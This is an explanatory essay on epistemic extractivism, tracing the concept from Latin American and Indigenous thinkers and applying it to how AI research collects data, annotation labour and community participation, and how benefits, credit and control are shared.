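# Epistemic extractivism in AI research: what communities should receive in return for data and participation

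## What is epistemic extractivism?

Epistemic extractivism means taking knowledge out of the setting that gives it meaning, for the taker's gain, without building a relationship with the people who hold it or giving them a return on their terms. The word "extractivism" comes from Latin American debates about mines, oil wells and plantations. In the early 2010s, Indigenous and Latin American thinkers began using it to describe what scientists, companies and universities did with Indigenous knowledge. Critics now apply it to research on artificial intelligence (AI), which depends on recordings, texts, images and human judgements, some of them from communities with little money and little say in what researchers build.

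### From raw materials to knowledge

In *Extractivism and neoextractivism*, the economist Alberto Acosta, a former energy and mines minister of Ecuador, uses "extractivism" for activities that remove large quantities of natural resources, process them little or not at all, and mostly export them. Besides the familiar cases of oil and minerals, he includes farming, forestry and even fishing, because people can cut a forest or exhaust a soil faster than it renews itself. He traces the pattern to the conquest of the Americas, Africa and Asia, when some regions began to specialise in raw materials and others in manufactured goods. The Transnational Institute and the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation published the chapter in English in 2013, two years after it appeared in Spanish.

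Physical damage is only part of the complaint against extractive industries. On Acosta's account, they also hire few people, buy their machinery and expertise abroad and often send their profits there too. The mine or oil field is an enclave, with hardly any links to the rest of the country's economy. Some countries export crude oil and then import petrol because they have too few refineries. The supplier sells the raw material and buys back the finished product without ever acquiring the skill to make it.

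Leanne Betasamosake Simpson extended this pattern to knowledge. She is a writer and scholar of the Mississauga Nishnaabeg, an Indigenous people whose territory lies on the north shore of Lake Ontario. In February 2013, the journalist Naomi Klein interviewed her about Idle No More, a wave of Indigenous protest against Canadian legislation on sovereignty and the environment. In the interview, *Dancing the World into Being* (Klein, 2013), Klein suggested that extraction goes beyond mining and drilling and is a mindset towards nature, ideas and people, and asked Simpson what it meant to her.

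Simpson answered that "extraction and assimilation go together". Extraction removes a thing from the relationships that give it meaning, and assimilation fits it into the culture of whoever took it. For instance, settlers adopted the canoe and the kayak without regard for the people whose knowledge produced them. Simpson lists knowledge alongside land, plants, animals, children and her own body, so she treats taking knowledge as part of colonialism, not just as a metaphor borrowed from mining.

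Her main example is about environmental policy. *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a United Nations commission, made "sustainable development" a common phrase, and a push followed to bring traditional Indigenous knowledge into environmental thinking. Simpson calls the approach "very extractivist". By her account, scientists and environmentalists looked for teachings they could use, separated them from the knowledge holders and the language, and fitted them into the thinking they already had, without holding a conversation on Indigenous terms.

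Simpson diagnoses a problem here without naming a particular project. Another story in the interview gives the diagnosis some substance. While explaining sustainable development to First Nations young people, Simpson asked Robin Greene, an elder from Shoal Lake, whether Anishinaabeg philosophy had an equivalent. Greene thought for a long time and said no, the concept was backwards. He said people should work out how much they can give up to promote more life, not how much development the earth can bear. A consultant who wanted only tips on sustainable development would have had to discard this answer, since it rejects the concept itself.

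When Klein asks for the alternative to extractivism, Simpson says responsibility, and then "deep reciprocity", which she explains as respect, relationship, responsibility and staying local. People who have to stay within fifty miles of what they took must live with the damage, which those who move on never see. Reciprocity in this sense is a continuing relationship in which each side gives and owes, so a single payment is not enough.

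Simpson is wary of payment on its own. Klein mentions chiefs who responded to the Canadian government's plans for $650 billion worth of resources by asking how their people could get a fair share. Simpson, borrowing from the activist Winona LaDuke, replies that the aim is "a different pie," not a bigger piece of this one. She says Indigenous communities have not had the right to say no to development. But she will not condemn communities that sign deals with mining and oil companies, because poverty leaves them few alternatives, and she doubts that Canadians who benefit from that poverty are entitled to judge them. By this standard, a community that receives a share of the proceeds but could never have refused has still undergone extraction, and outsiders should not blame it for accepting the share.

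### How an idea changes hands

Ramón Grosfoguel, a decolonial theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, built a theory on these remarks. Decolonial theory holds that colonial hierarchies of race and knowledge outlived colonial rule. In *Del extractivismo económico al extractivismo epistémico y ontológico*, Grosfoguel (2016) credits Simpson with the concept of "cognitive extractivism". In the interview, she said "intellectual extraction" and "cognitive extraction"; Grosfoguel mostly writes "epistemic extractivism".

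The process starts when an outsider treats a people's ideas as something to collect, instead of learning what they mean through conversation between equals. The outsider takes an idea out of the context that produced it, removes its politics by dropping whatever challenged the outsider's own way of life, and then gives it a new meaning that fits Western culture. A company can make money from the idea, for instance through a patent. An academic can pass it off as original work and gain what Grosfoguel calls symbolic capital, meaning reputation and standing. The people who produced the idea receive neither the money nor the reputation.

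An exchange from the interview illustrates the whole sequence. Klein brings up "the seventh generation", the principle of planning for descendants seven generations ahead, and Simpson finishes her sentence by saying that someone will put it on toilet paper and sell it. A company that does this takes the principle from the people who follow it, drops the obligation, and uses the environmental appeal to sell paper.

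Grosfoguel's theory differs from an ordinary complaint about plagiarism because his extractor removes an idea's politics to make it sell better, whereas a plagiarist wants the idea intact. The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff, in a 2022 passage that appears in Concept Cartography's *epistemic extractivism*, says the key feature is that the extractivist treats knowledge as "separable from its origin, without subsequent loss", and so as a commodity over which contracts can grant exclusive rights. Her definition also covers knowledge with no obvious political content, such as what people know about a plant. Philosophers also use related terms, including epistemic appropriation (using a group's ideas while cutting the group out of the benefit) and epistemic exploitation (expecting marginalized people to explain their own oppression, usually unpaid).

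Grosfoguel is more cautious than the rhetoric of plunder and theft suggests. In the longer version of the article, *Del «extractivismo económico» al «extractivismo epistémico» y al «extractivismo ontológico»*, Grosfoguel (2016) keeps the terms in quotation marks, says they are not finished definitions, and warns against treating economic and epistemic extractivism as equivalent. He still suspects that the two are strongly linked. He thinks both rest on a habit of turning people, living things and ideas into objects for use, and he offers a hunch that epistemic extractivism may even be a condition that makes economic extractivism possible.

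Grosfoguel also quotes a narrower definition from Eduardo Gudynas, a Uruguayan researcher, who reserves "extractivism" for natural resources removed in large volume or at high intensity, mainly for export raw or barely processed. That definition excludes much mining and any taking of ideas. Gudynas edited the journal issue that carried the longer article and, as Grosfoguel acknowledges, does not share many of its premises. The disagreement is partly about words. Even if Gudynas is right to keep the term narrow, one can still ask whether knowledge leaves a community the way crude oil leaves Acosta's exporting countries, with the valuable stages of the work happening elsewhere.

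Grosfoguel writes that a culture has every right to take from other cultures. The problem arises, he says, when one culture destroys another and, in the process, appropriates its contributions and erases the memory of the people who made them. This is a demanding test, since it requires both destruction and erasure, and some of his own examples do not clearly meet it. He says that modern science began in a massive act of epistemic extractivism, because European scholars drew on Muslim scientists and philosophers whom later histories left out. Copernicus, for instance, used mathematics that Ibn al-Shatir of Damascus had developed less than two hundred years earlier (Grosfoguel says three hundred). The complaint about erasure is fair, but by Grosfoguel's own account the destruction came later, with colonization, and the original borrowing looks like the kind he allows.

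The theory is stronger where one side sets the terms and the other cannot refuse. Grosfoguel does not accept formal consent as proof that a community could refuse. He calls the "prior consultation" that companies hold with communities before a mining project a joke in bad taste, because companies buy some leaders and armed groups attack the communities that resist. In Colombia, he says, paramilitaries empty a territory, and officials then declare the consultation void because nobody lives there. He documents no specific case, so this is an accusation, not evidence. Simpson has the same worry about agreement under pressure.

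### The charge against decolonial scholars

Some of the sharpest criticism is of academics who say they oppose such extraction. The Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui, who is of Aymara and European descent, published her criticism in Spanish in 2010, three years before Simpson's interview, and without using the word "extractivism". The English version, *Ch'ixinakax utxiwa*, argues that scholars of decoloniality, mainly in the global North, take over the language and ideas of Indigenous scholars without addressing the power relations between them. The ideas lose their context and their politics, and Indigenous scholars end up at the margins of their own debates. In a filmed conversation that Grosfoguel quotes, she describes this in terms similar to Acosta's: those at the bottom supply the raw material and get back the finished product from those at the top.

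Her criticism is aimed at Walter Mignolo, an Argentine-born theorist at Duke University in the United States, who took up her work on oral history and on "internal colonialism", the survival of colonial domination inside an independent country. She says he then regurgitated it in a "profoundly depoliticized" discourse about otherness. An editor also pressed her to cite decolonial theorists from the North before publishing her paper, according to Jermani Ojeda Ludena's review of the essay. Grosfoguel says these theorists were Mignolo and Aníbal Quijano, a Peruvian sociologist, and that she and other Latin American authors had produced the same theories decades before them.

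Grosfoguel adopts the criticism but faults Quijano and Mignolo for different things. He criticizes Quijano for not crediting Indigenous thinkers. In Quijano's 2012 article on *Buen Vivir* ("living well"), an Andean idea that Indigenous intellectuals have written about at length, Grosfoguel counts twenty references: about seventeen to Quijano himself, two to his disciples, one to a British historian and none to an Indigenous thinker. Grosfoguel's objection to Mignolo is a lack of commitment. He says Mignolo uses ideas from peoples in struggle with no political tie to their movements, and collects the academic rewards.

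The evidence for these charges is uneven. Anyone can check Quijano's bibliography, but the claim that Mignolo publicly called Indigenous thought a "mine" rests on Grosfoguel's account of what he witnessed, and he reports no reply from either man. The division is still useful because it shows that a scholar can give credit without building a relationship. Rivera Cusicanqui says that Mignolo praised her for a time, but the praise did not address her objection. The same point could be made about Grosfoguel, who holds a post at a leading American university and built a well-known theory from an interview with Simpson, an Indigenous woman. He names her, quotes her at length and describes himself as thinking "together and with" activist intellectuals, but Simpson is the one to judge whether that amounts to deep reciprocity.

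Later writers have applied the term widely. Andrade (2025), in *Extrativismo epistêmico no Brasil*, uses it for the way Western philosophy and psychoanalysis absorb dissident Brazilian thought as "academic commodities", and others have applied it to research among people living with poverty, homelessness and mental illness in Quebec. A recent dispute shows how broadly it can be used. In December 2025 the Venezuelan sociologist Esther Pineda G. accused the French historian Ivan Jablonka of appropriating the thesis, title and even the cover of her 2019 book on "femicidal culture". Jablonka replied that he had not read it. Tec de Monterrey's *Let's Talk About Epistemic Extractivism* treats that reply as further proof of an imbalance in which Latin American scholars must know European work while Europeans may ignore theirs. The imbalance may well exist, but if Jablonka had not read the book,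 he took nothing from it. His fault would then be neglect, which needs a different remedy from extraction.

### How AI research uses data and people

AI research depends on other people's material because most current systems learn from examples. To build a program that turns speech into text, researchers collect recordings and pair each one with a written transcript. They give these pairs to a model, which is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The model produces a transcript of each recording, and a training program measures how far it is from the correct one and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error slightly. Training consists of repeating this over many hours of speech. Researchers hold back some recordings to test the model, since it can do well on examples it was trained on and badly on new ones.

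A dataset is an organised collection of such examples, used for training or testing. Its contents largely determine whom the system works well for. A speech model trained mostly on one accent will mishear others, and speakers of a language with few recordings will get a poor system or none. Researchers therefore have a reason to seek out speakers of small languages, or people whose faces, bodies or ways of speaking are rare in existing collections.

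Raw recordings and images usually need annotation before they are useful. Annotators transcribe speech, mark the objects in a picture, or judge whether a sentence is an insult. They follow written guidelines, and often several people label the same item so that researchers can compare their answers and settle disagreements, for instance by majority vote. Whoever writes the guidelines has a lot of power, because the system will not learn a distinction that the permitted labels leave out, even if it matters to a community. For example, a word may be a slur from a stranger but affectionate among friends.

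The large language models behind chatbots use the same principle on a bigger scale. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of web pages, books and other writing. Most of the writers never had any contact with the developers. People then write sample answers or choose the better of two replies, and the developers train the model further on these answers and choices. Models now produce some of them too.

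People become part of AI research in several ways. Some knowingly record their voices or donate photographs, and some annotate data for wages. Others advise in interviews, workshops or trials of an early version, and researchers commonly call these people participants. Many more are in the data without knowing it. Other teams can copy a dataset, merge it with their own and use it years later to train systems that the first team never planned. The owner of a trained model can then distribute it without the data and sell access to it, including to the people whose recordings went into it.

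## How can an AI research project extract from a community?

An AI project usually begins with a research question. The team then finds people, collects and annotates data, publishes a paper and releases what it has made, and sometimes a company builds a product on the result. Something of value can leave the community at each stage, even if nobody acts in bad faith. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) similarly argue that the harms of tests that rank AI systems come from "individually defensible practices" that people in the field treat as normal.

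### From a research question to a dataset

When a team chooses its problem, it also decides what will count as success. *Beyond Good Intentions* (2026), a critique of research on languages with little digital data, objects to papers that justify a new dataset mainly by pointing out that none exists and then promise wider social benefits. The lack of a dataset is often reason enough for a publication, but it does not show that speakers need the dataset. The critique asks for evidence of demand or use. Inviting the community later does not repair a poor choice of problem, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that participation tends to feel tokenistic when it begins after a team has fixed its aims and datasets.

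Researchers also tend to control recruitment. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 projects that involved outsiders in developing AI found their participants. According to its appendix, researchers made first contact in 24 projects and participants did in five. In four, the two roles blurred, and in six, the coders could not tell who had made first contact with at least one group (a few projects fall into two categories). Twenty of the 37 did not fully explain how they had recruited everyone. These counts are not rates for the whole field, because the team chose projects for variety. The set includes ImageNet, a huge photo collection whose participants were online workers.

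The team also interviewed five researchers about what happened after recruitment. All five relied heavily on personal contacts, since cold calls had mixed results. A colleague of one interviewee emailed dozens of local nonprofits and found no partner. The career need for papers and technical novelty made lasting partnerships harder, as did the scarcity of money for maintaining finished systems. Three of the five said that systems they had built for nonprofits were no longer in use after the handover. By then the researchers had often moved to another university.

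The researchers kept their publications, but some partners also benefited. According to the interviewees, some gained funding, standing with governments, better ways of collecting data or a working knowledge of AI. One nonprofit benefited from the research although it chose not to use the algorithm day to day. These accounts rely on researchers' memories. Kim and colleagues did not interview any community groups, and they acknowledge that the analysis is incomplete without them.

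Researchers can scrape the web, using a program to copy text, images or recordings, without recruiting anyone. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026), which covers two West African languages, notes that teams built the scraped collections without explicit consent from the communities. Some of the text comes from state media or the Jehovah's Witnesses website, so a model trained on it may pick up a slant that conflicts with speakers' own values.

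Annotation takes knowledge more directly, since annotators have to understand a word or an image before they can label it. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes a pattern in which communities supply intensive labour without matching recognition, money or say over the models. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) recounts that more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped to check ImageNet's roughly 14 million images, and that researchers who publish such datasets often fail to discuss the people who did this work.

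### Papers, benchmarks and open data

Researchers build their reputations by publishing the data. They collect citations, and their dataset may become a benchmark, a set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. According to Branford and Kraft, a laboratory whose system gets the top score gains praise, downloads, citations and public trust. They add that these rewards go increasingly to laboratories with industry money as systems become more expensive to build. None of these benefits automatically reach the people who wrote, translated or labelled the questions.

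A benchmark can still help a community. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes plans for 600 English test items with translations into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two Namibian languages. The benchmark would give any research team a baseline to cite and put pressure on technology companies, which seldom explain how they decide which languages to support. The benefit to researchers is more certain, because they can cite the baseline as soon as it is public, while speakers get a better tool only if a company responds to the pressure.

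Releasing data openly carries a risk even when the community runs the project. Birhane and colleagues' example is Masakhane, a grassroots network for African language technology. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined, chose their own roles and voted on meeting agendas. They produced 46 benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more data and computing power could use this work to improve their own products, give the network nothing, and become the recognised authorities on African languages. They do not claim that any company had already done so. *Plurification in/of language technology* (2026) raises a similar worry about community language data that anyone can download.

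### Thuy and the image model

*Provocation* (Dalal, Hall and Johnson, 2024) uses an invented case to trace who benefits from a commercial project. Thuy is an activist in Vietnam who works to preserve the country's culture. A technology company invites her and other advocates to label photographs of Vietnamese cultural artefacts to improve its text-to-image model, which makes pictures from written descriptions and depicts some cultures badly. Thuy is glad to help, but the company pays the advocates only once and gives them no ownership or control of the data or the model.

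The company expects Vietnamese people to benefit because the model will depict them accurately. They could make pictures for school or their own projects, and advertisers and textbook publishers could show Vietnamese life without mistakes. Dalal and colleagues identify barriers to such benefits, and putting these in order shows how many conditions must be met before Vietnamese people benefit.

| Who uses the model | What has to happen | How it can fail |
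|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The labels improve the pictures | Researchers do not yet fully know how to turn community feedback into better depictions |
| Thuy's community | People can afford the improved model | The company puts it behind a paywall |
| Thuy's community | People can reach and operate it | Internet connections are unreliable, or the interface shuts some people out |
| Advertisers, publishers, artists | They choose to show Vietnamese people accurately | Commercial incentives in the media favour other images |
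| Advertisers, publishers, artists | Audiences change their attitudes | People see the pictures and think as they did before |
| Advertisers, publishers, artists | New attitudes bring political power or better living conditions | Media scholars find that visibility alone does not do this |
| Anyone | The gains outweigh the new harms | Publishers stop consulting and paying Vietnamese people, or others use the model for impersonation, misinformation or sexual images |

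The benefit that passes through advertisers and publishers depends on five of these steps. If, for illustration, each step independently had a 70 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only about 17 per cent of the time, so a series of plausible steps can lead to an unlikely result. The company is much more likely to benefit, because it needs only better pictures and customers who will pay for them. If it charges for the new version, it sells Thuy's community an improvement that depended on the community's labour. The company could limit misuse, but Dalal and colleagues point out that limits may conflict with profit.

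The case cannot show how often this happens. Dalal and colleagues drew on their experience as AI researchers, but they call the story speculative and ask for studies of real projects. The case may also set too high a standard. Someone who cares about Vietnamese culture may value an accurate picture for its own sake, whether or not it brings political power, and a free version of the model would remove the paywall. Thuy was also paid, unlike most people in scraped datasets. The project is still extractive in Simpson and Grosfoguel's sense, because the company decided what to give in return and the relationship ended with the payment. Dalal and colleagues want developers to tell participants what the promised benefits depend on, not to stop inviting people like Thuy.

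### Scraping, consultation and shared control

People whose words or pictures researchers scrape cannot refuse, set conditions or even find out that the project exists. Some scholars count this as a passive form of participation. Birhane and colleagues reject that use of the word because they think people participate only if they know they are doing so.

In a one-off consultation, people know about the project, but the organisers choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Consultation need not be extractive. *Bridging Research and Practice Through Conversation* (Russo, Xu et al., 2024) describes how quantitative researchers talked with more than 20 practitioners, including social workers and a lawyer, over three years without a research agenda. Each practitioner had editorial control over the blog post about their conversation. When the researchers later decided to write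 an academic paper, they analysed their own experiences, because the practitioners had not agreed to become research subjects. The researchers still gained a publication from hours the practitioners had volunteered, but they used the conversations only as the practitioners had allowed.

Shared control means that participants can change a project's aim, withhold the data or stop the work. Masakhane, for instance, set up forums where members could object to decisions or veto them. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform that the community runs to document Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea. It also cites evidence from the Pacific that community-led documentation can produce larger and better datasets than visiting linguists do, so sharing control need not lower quality.

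Shared control is fragile if the institution that grants it can also take it back. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) traces participatory design, in which users help design technology, to Scandinavian workplaces where trade unions supported the workers. One of these projects, UTOPIA, produced a legal agreement backed by union authority. As the method moved into North American computing research, designers kept the workshops but largely lost the idea that participants need power of their own. By that standard, a company does not share control of anything important with an advisory board it can dissolve.

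### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means presenting a project as participatory when the participants had little influence on it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) extends this warning to machine learning, citing development agencies that claimed local participation based on "manufactured consent". Birhane and colleagues describe an older example from British colonial Africa in the 1920s, where administrators ruled through local chiefs and used the appearance of participation to claim legitimacy. They also quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" but ends with "they profit".

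Participation-washing commonly happens when participants are brought in too late. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, notes that designers have often made the important decisions before participants arrive. The participants comment on details, and the workshop then makes it easier to introduce a system that they could not have refused. Language can also disguise extraction. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), drawing on Sloane and colleagues, describes a facade of inclusivity that hides cheap or free annotation labour.

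The organisers gain a reputation for listening even when a workshop changes nothing, and the community cannot easily take that reputation back. Outsiders cannot always tell that this has happened, because such a workshop may look the same in a published paper as one that changed the project. It helps to ask whether the participants could have altered the aim or stopped the work, and what happened if they tried.

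The available evidence suggests that participants usually have little influence. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review that found most participatory AI work informs or consults people without sharing power with them. Ten of the projects that Kim and colleagues coded gave at least one group "own", the highest of their four levels of influence. Because the team looked for a variety of projects, these ten probably show what is possible more than what is common.

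Sloane and colleagues offer an economic explanation. A company makes money from software by selling it in new places at little extra cost, while a partnership has to start again in each place with different people. The company may pay for consultation early on and then expect the product to spread without it. They advise treating participation as work, which means asking for consent, letting people opt out and offering compensation. They also want a public database of failed participation projects. An interviewee of Kim and colleagues similarly said that researchers can learn at least as much from a project's failures as from its successes.

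### When inclusion is the reason for taking

Evidence of bias gives researchers a respectable reason to collect more data. *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) cites a 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs had error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. The obvious remedy is to collect more photographs of darker-skinned women, so their absence from the data makes their faces valuable to the companies whose products failed them.

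*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) describes this problem in research on Bengali sentiment analysis, in which programs judge whether a text is positive or negative. Collecting a neglected group's social media posts may correct its absence from datasets, but it also exposes the group to surveillance, which the sociologist Ruha Benjamin calls the "visibility trap". Many users also do not expect researchers to use their posts. The Bengali study therefore used 19 existing datasets, averaging 16,415 labelled items each, instead of collecting social media posts. This spared people further collection but could not undo whatever the original collectors had done.

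A more accurate system may also be worse for the people in the data. Birhane and colleagues give the example of computer vision that authorities use to target refugees, where better performance means more harm. Dalal and colleagues mention queer scholars who noticed that voice-cloning tools copied gay speakers poorly. The scholars decided against building a better tool because others could use it to mock or monitor gay people.

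These examples do not show that groups are better off left out of the data. Speakers of a neglected language may badly want a translation tool that works, and both Birhane and colleagues and Dalal and colleagues want marginalized people to have a larger part in AI. Researchers who measure a bias have a good reason to approach the affected group, but its members may not want that particular gap closed.

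### Colonial relations in AI

Muldoon and Wu place these practices in a longer history using the "colonial matrix of power", a concept from Quijano, the sociologist Grosfoguel criticized for not citing Indigenous thinkers. Quijano argued that colonial powers controlled the economy, political authority, gender and knowledge together, and that this arrangement outlived their formal empires. Muldoon and Wu focus on the economy and knowledge, and make three arguments about AI.

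The first kind of extraction is material. AI needs hardware made with minerals. Africa supplies 60 per cent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, and people near the mines often bear the pollution and gain the least from the sale. Acosta described this pattern in countries that export raw materials.

Muldoon and Wu then argue that AI divides labour internationally. Most of the well-paid software jobs are in rich Western countries, while much of the data labelling goes to poorer ones. Their main example is Sama, a San Francisco company that employed Kenyan workers to label toxic text for OpenAI. Workers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, depending on their performance, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. They worked nine-hour shifts reading descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, and some reported lasting mental harm.

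They argue that developers present AI systems as neutral and universal even though the systems reflect Western data and values. For example, 45 per cent of the images in ImageNet came from the United States, and only about 1 per cent each from China and India.

Muldoon and Wu offer a theoretical synthesis and collect no new data. Its breadth helps show a pattern of extraction, but it groups together wrongs that need different remedies. Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text from the internet suffered low pay and psychological harm, but OpenAI was not taking Kenyan knowledge. Better wages and medical care would address much of that harm but would not help a community whose recordings a company had copied. Muldoon and Wu also warn against sorting the world into oppressors and oppressed, noting that European powers exploited China, which now pursues its own expansion and aims to lead in AI.

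Muldoon and Wu say that Western technology companies hold most of the computing power, private datasets and highly paid staff that AI development requires. This helps to explain why well-meaning projects can enrich those companies. Masakhane's members can decide together to publish their translations, but a company with far more computing power is better able to turn them into a product.

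## What has a community lost if its data can be copied?

Mining copper ore leaves less of it in the ground, but when a research team copies a recorded story, the storyteller still has the recording and can still tell the story. Economists call such goods non-rival, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A sceptic can therefore say that "extraction" is only a metaphor, one that directs the outrage plunder deserves at an act that takes nothing from its supposed victims.

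This objection does not apply to every case. Concept Cartography lists museum collections of artefacts and human remains as examples of epistemic extractivism, along with patents on plant material. The museum holds the only original, and a patent owner can stop other people from selling products the patent covers, perhaps including those who first knew the plant's uses. A speech dataset is usually neither a sole original nor a patent. If copying it wrongs a community, either the taker has used up something other than the recordings, or taking can be wrong even when nobody ends up with less.

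### When both sides gain

People can fairly complain about a deal that leaves them better off. In an invented example, speakers of a small language spend 500 hours recording speech and value that time at $10,000. A company pays them $15,000, spends $600,000 on engineers and computers, and earns $1,000,000 from a transcription service. The speakers gain $5,000 and the company gains $385,000, so the speakers get about 1.3 per cent of the total gain.

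That figure looks unfair, but whether it is depends on the rule for dividing the gain.

| Rule for dividing the $390,000 (invented figures) | Speakers gain | Company gains |
|---|---|---|
| The contract as signed | $5,000 | $385,000 |
| In proportion to what each side put in ($10,000 and $600,000) | about $6,400 | about $383,600 |
| Equally, because neither side could have built the service alone | $195,000 | $195,000 |
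| By competition, if another community offers equally good recordings | close to $0 | close to $390,000 |

If each side should gain in proportion to its costs, the contract is nearly fair. If each should gain equally because both were indispensable, the company owes the speakers another $190,000. The last row shows what a market tends to do, which is to pay people based on how easily a buyer can replace them, not how much their contribution matters. A poor community is also less able to hold out for a better offer, so its signature shows only that the deal is better than no deal, not that it is fair. Simpson made a similar point about communities that sign with mining companies.

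The company can reply that it took the risk. If only six in ten such services earned the million and the others earned nothing, average revenue would be $600,000, which would cover the company's costs and leave nothing for the speakers' time. This is a good argument against a large payment in advance, but a weaker one against a share of the revenue, which the company would pay only if the service succeeded.

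The ease of copying strengthens the case for sharing the gains with the community. A mine sells each tonne once, whereas a company can use the same 500 hours of recordings in every later version of its service. The speakers lose nothing more when the recordings are reused, but there are more gains to share.

Academic researchers often gain things other than money from their research. *On Epistemic Appropriation* (Davis 2018) describes university researchers who study how poverty affects schoolchildren. They obtain consent and protect everyone's anonymity. They do not pay the pupils, parents and teachers, because participation must be voluntary, and they cannot credit them, because it must be confidential. The researchers gain publications, promotions and salaries that let them live near good schools. The research is meant to improve poor schools, but by the time it influences policy, if it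 ever does, the pupils have grown up and may be sending their own children to equally bad schools.

Davis presents this as an illustration and gives no data on how often it happens. The researchers' promotions took nothing from the pupils, so the complaint is about how the benefits were divided, not about a loss. It still has merit, because the researchers followed the usual ethical rules and those rules helped produce the result.

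### Credit

Davis uses the school case to explain epistemic appropriation, which combines two harms. In epistemic detachment, an idea from a marginalized group spreads but is no longer associated with the people who produced it. In epistemic misdirection, the benefits of the idea go disproportionately to people who already have more power.

Her historical example is Harriet Taylor Mill. In 1851 the Westminster Review published "The Enfranchisement of Women" under the name of her husband, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, though scholars now widely believe that she wrote it. Davis does not think he exploited her. More probably, the couple doubted that British readers would take such an argument seriously from a woman. His name probably brought the essay more readers, but commentators went on to judge her harshly as a thinker, and readers took her work as evidence of his ability. She lost the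 reputation that the essay earned, even though the text itself was intact.

Someone who cares more about the cause than the credit may think this is a good bargain. Davis considers the same defence for the television series *Orange Is the New Black*. Its creator, Jenji Kohan, called the white middle-class heroine her "Trojan Horse" for bringing the stories of Black, Latina and older women prisoners to a network that would not have bought them otherwise. Davis agrees that the series made these women more visible, but objects that their stories still revolved around the heroine and that the writers were overwhelmingly white.

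This defence holds when the contributors themselves prefer reach or privacy to recognition, but not when researchers make that choice for them. Many people who donate recordings would rather stay anonymous, and a dataset can name the community that made it without naming individuals. Recognised expertise also brings later grants, invitations and influence, all of which are limited. If outsiders treat a laboratory as the authority on a language, they are less likely to consult the people who speak it.

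### Control and competition

Sojourner Truth, an American campaigner against slavery and for women's rights who had herself been enslaved, had reason to complain about another writer's use of her story, even though she could still tell it herself. In 1863, the novelist Harriet Beecher Stowe published an article about a visit Truth had made ten years earlier. Stowe gave Truth an artificial dialect, portrayed her as an exotic African although she was born in New York State, and wrote that she was dead, twenty years before she died. By Davis's account, Stowe probably earned $200. Truth made part of her living by selling her biography at twenty-five cents a copy, and would have had to sell 800 copies to take in as much. She had to correct Stowe's article publicly and direct readers to her book.

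Truth had dictated that book to Olive Gilbert, a white friend, but Truth owned it and kept the income. The problem was therefore who controlled the written version and who earned money from it, not that someone else had written the story down.

*Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito, 2025) calls this kind of control epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to govern how they know themselves and how the world knows them. It includes a community's ability to create its own vocabulary, so researchers can violate it by replacing participants' words with technical terms, even if they report the facts correctly. The paper's evidence is six stories from two trans women, which illustrate the harm but cannot show how common it is.

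However, nobody has ever fully controlled what others know or say about them. A listener could always repeat a story, and a general right to prevent this would let communities silence journalists, critics and their own dissidents. Communities therefore should not have a right to approve everything that outsiders learn, but they could still have a right to set conditions on material they hand over. A storyteller can choose the audience, hear about misuse and refuse next time. Once a recording of the story is in a public dataset, the storyteller can do none of these things, because nobody can recall every copy.

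The copying objection fails completely for some knowledge, because copying can use up secrecy much as mining uses up ore. If a researcher publishes a story that only initiated adults may hear, the adults still know it, but it is no longer restricted, and they cannot make it restricted again.

Products built on the data can also take away people's income. In the invented example, suppose two speakers each earn $10,000 a year as transcribers and lose all their work to the new service. The community loses $20,000 in the first year, four times what it gained from the recordings. Competition doesn't normally wrong anyone, and the transcribers' customers, who may be speakers too, now pay less. But the transcribers have a better complaint than most people who lose to a competitor, because their own voices may have trained the service.

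A far worse history shows that people can be harmed by the spread of knowledge they still have. Science for the People's *Reclaiming Epistemic Diversity* notes that peoples in Mesoamerica played a ball game, ōllamaliztli, with a rubber ball long before there was industrial demand for rubber. When demand grew in the nineteenth century, rubber producers in the Amazon basin seized Indigenous land, forced Indigenous people to work and carried out massacres, including the Putumayo genocide. Indigenous peoples still knew how to use rubber, but their knowledge had become valuable to people who wanted their land and labour. The main wrongs were violence and dispossession, which can be condemned without a theory of knowledge.

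### Meaning

Alcoff's definition, quoted earlier, suggests a more philosophical reply to the copying objection. Alcoff (2022) argues in *Extractivist epistemologies* that certain ideas about reality and knowledge grew out of extractive projects. One is that knowledge can leave its source without loss, which the objection assumes. But an idea with a bad origin can still be true, so the reply works only if something is lost.

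One plausible loss is the context that gives the data meaning. *A dataset without a code book* (2024) compares openly released ethnographic material, which researchers gather by living or working closely with people, to a dataset without the document that explains what each variable means. Much of the material's meaning depends on the fieldworker's knowledge of who was speaking, to whom and why. *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted* (2025) raises a related concern about AI tools for interviews and other qualitative research. Tools that ignore context can produce results that look complete but leave out the contradictions and points of view that made the material worth collecting.

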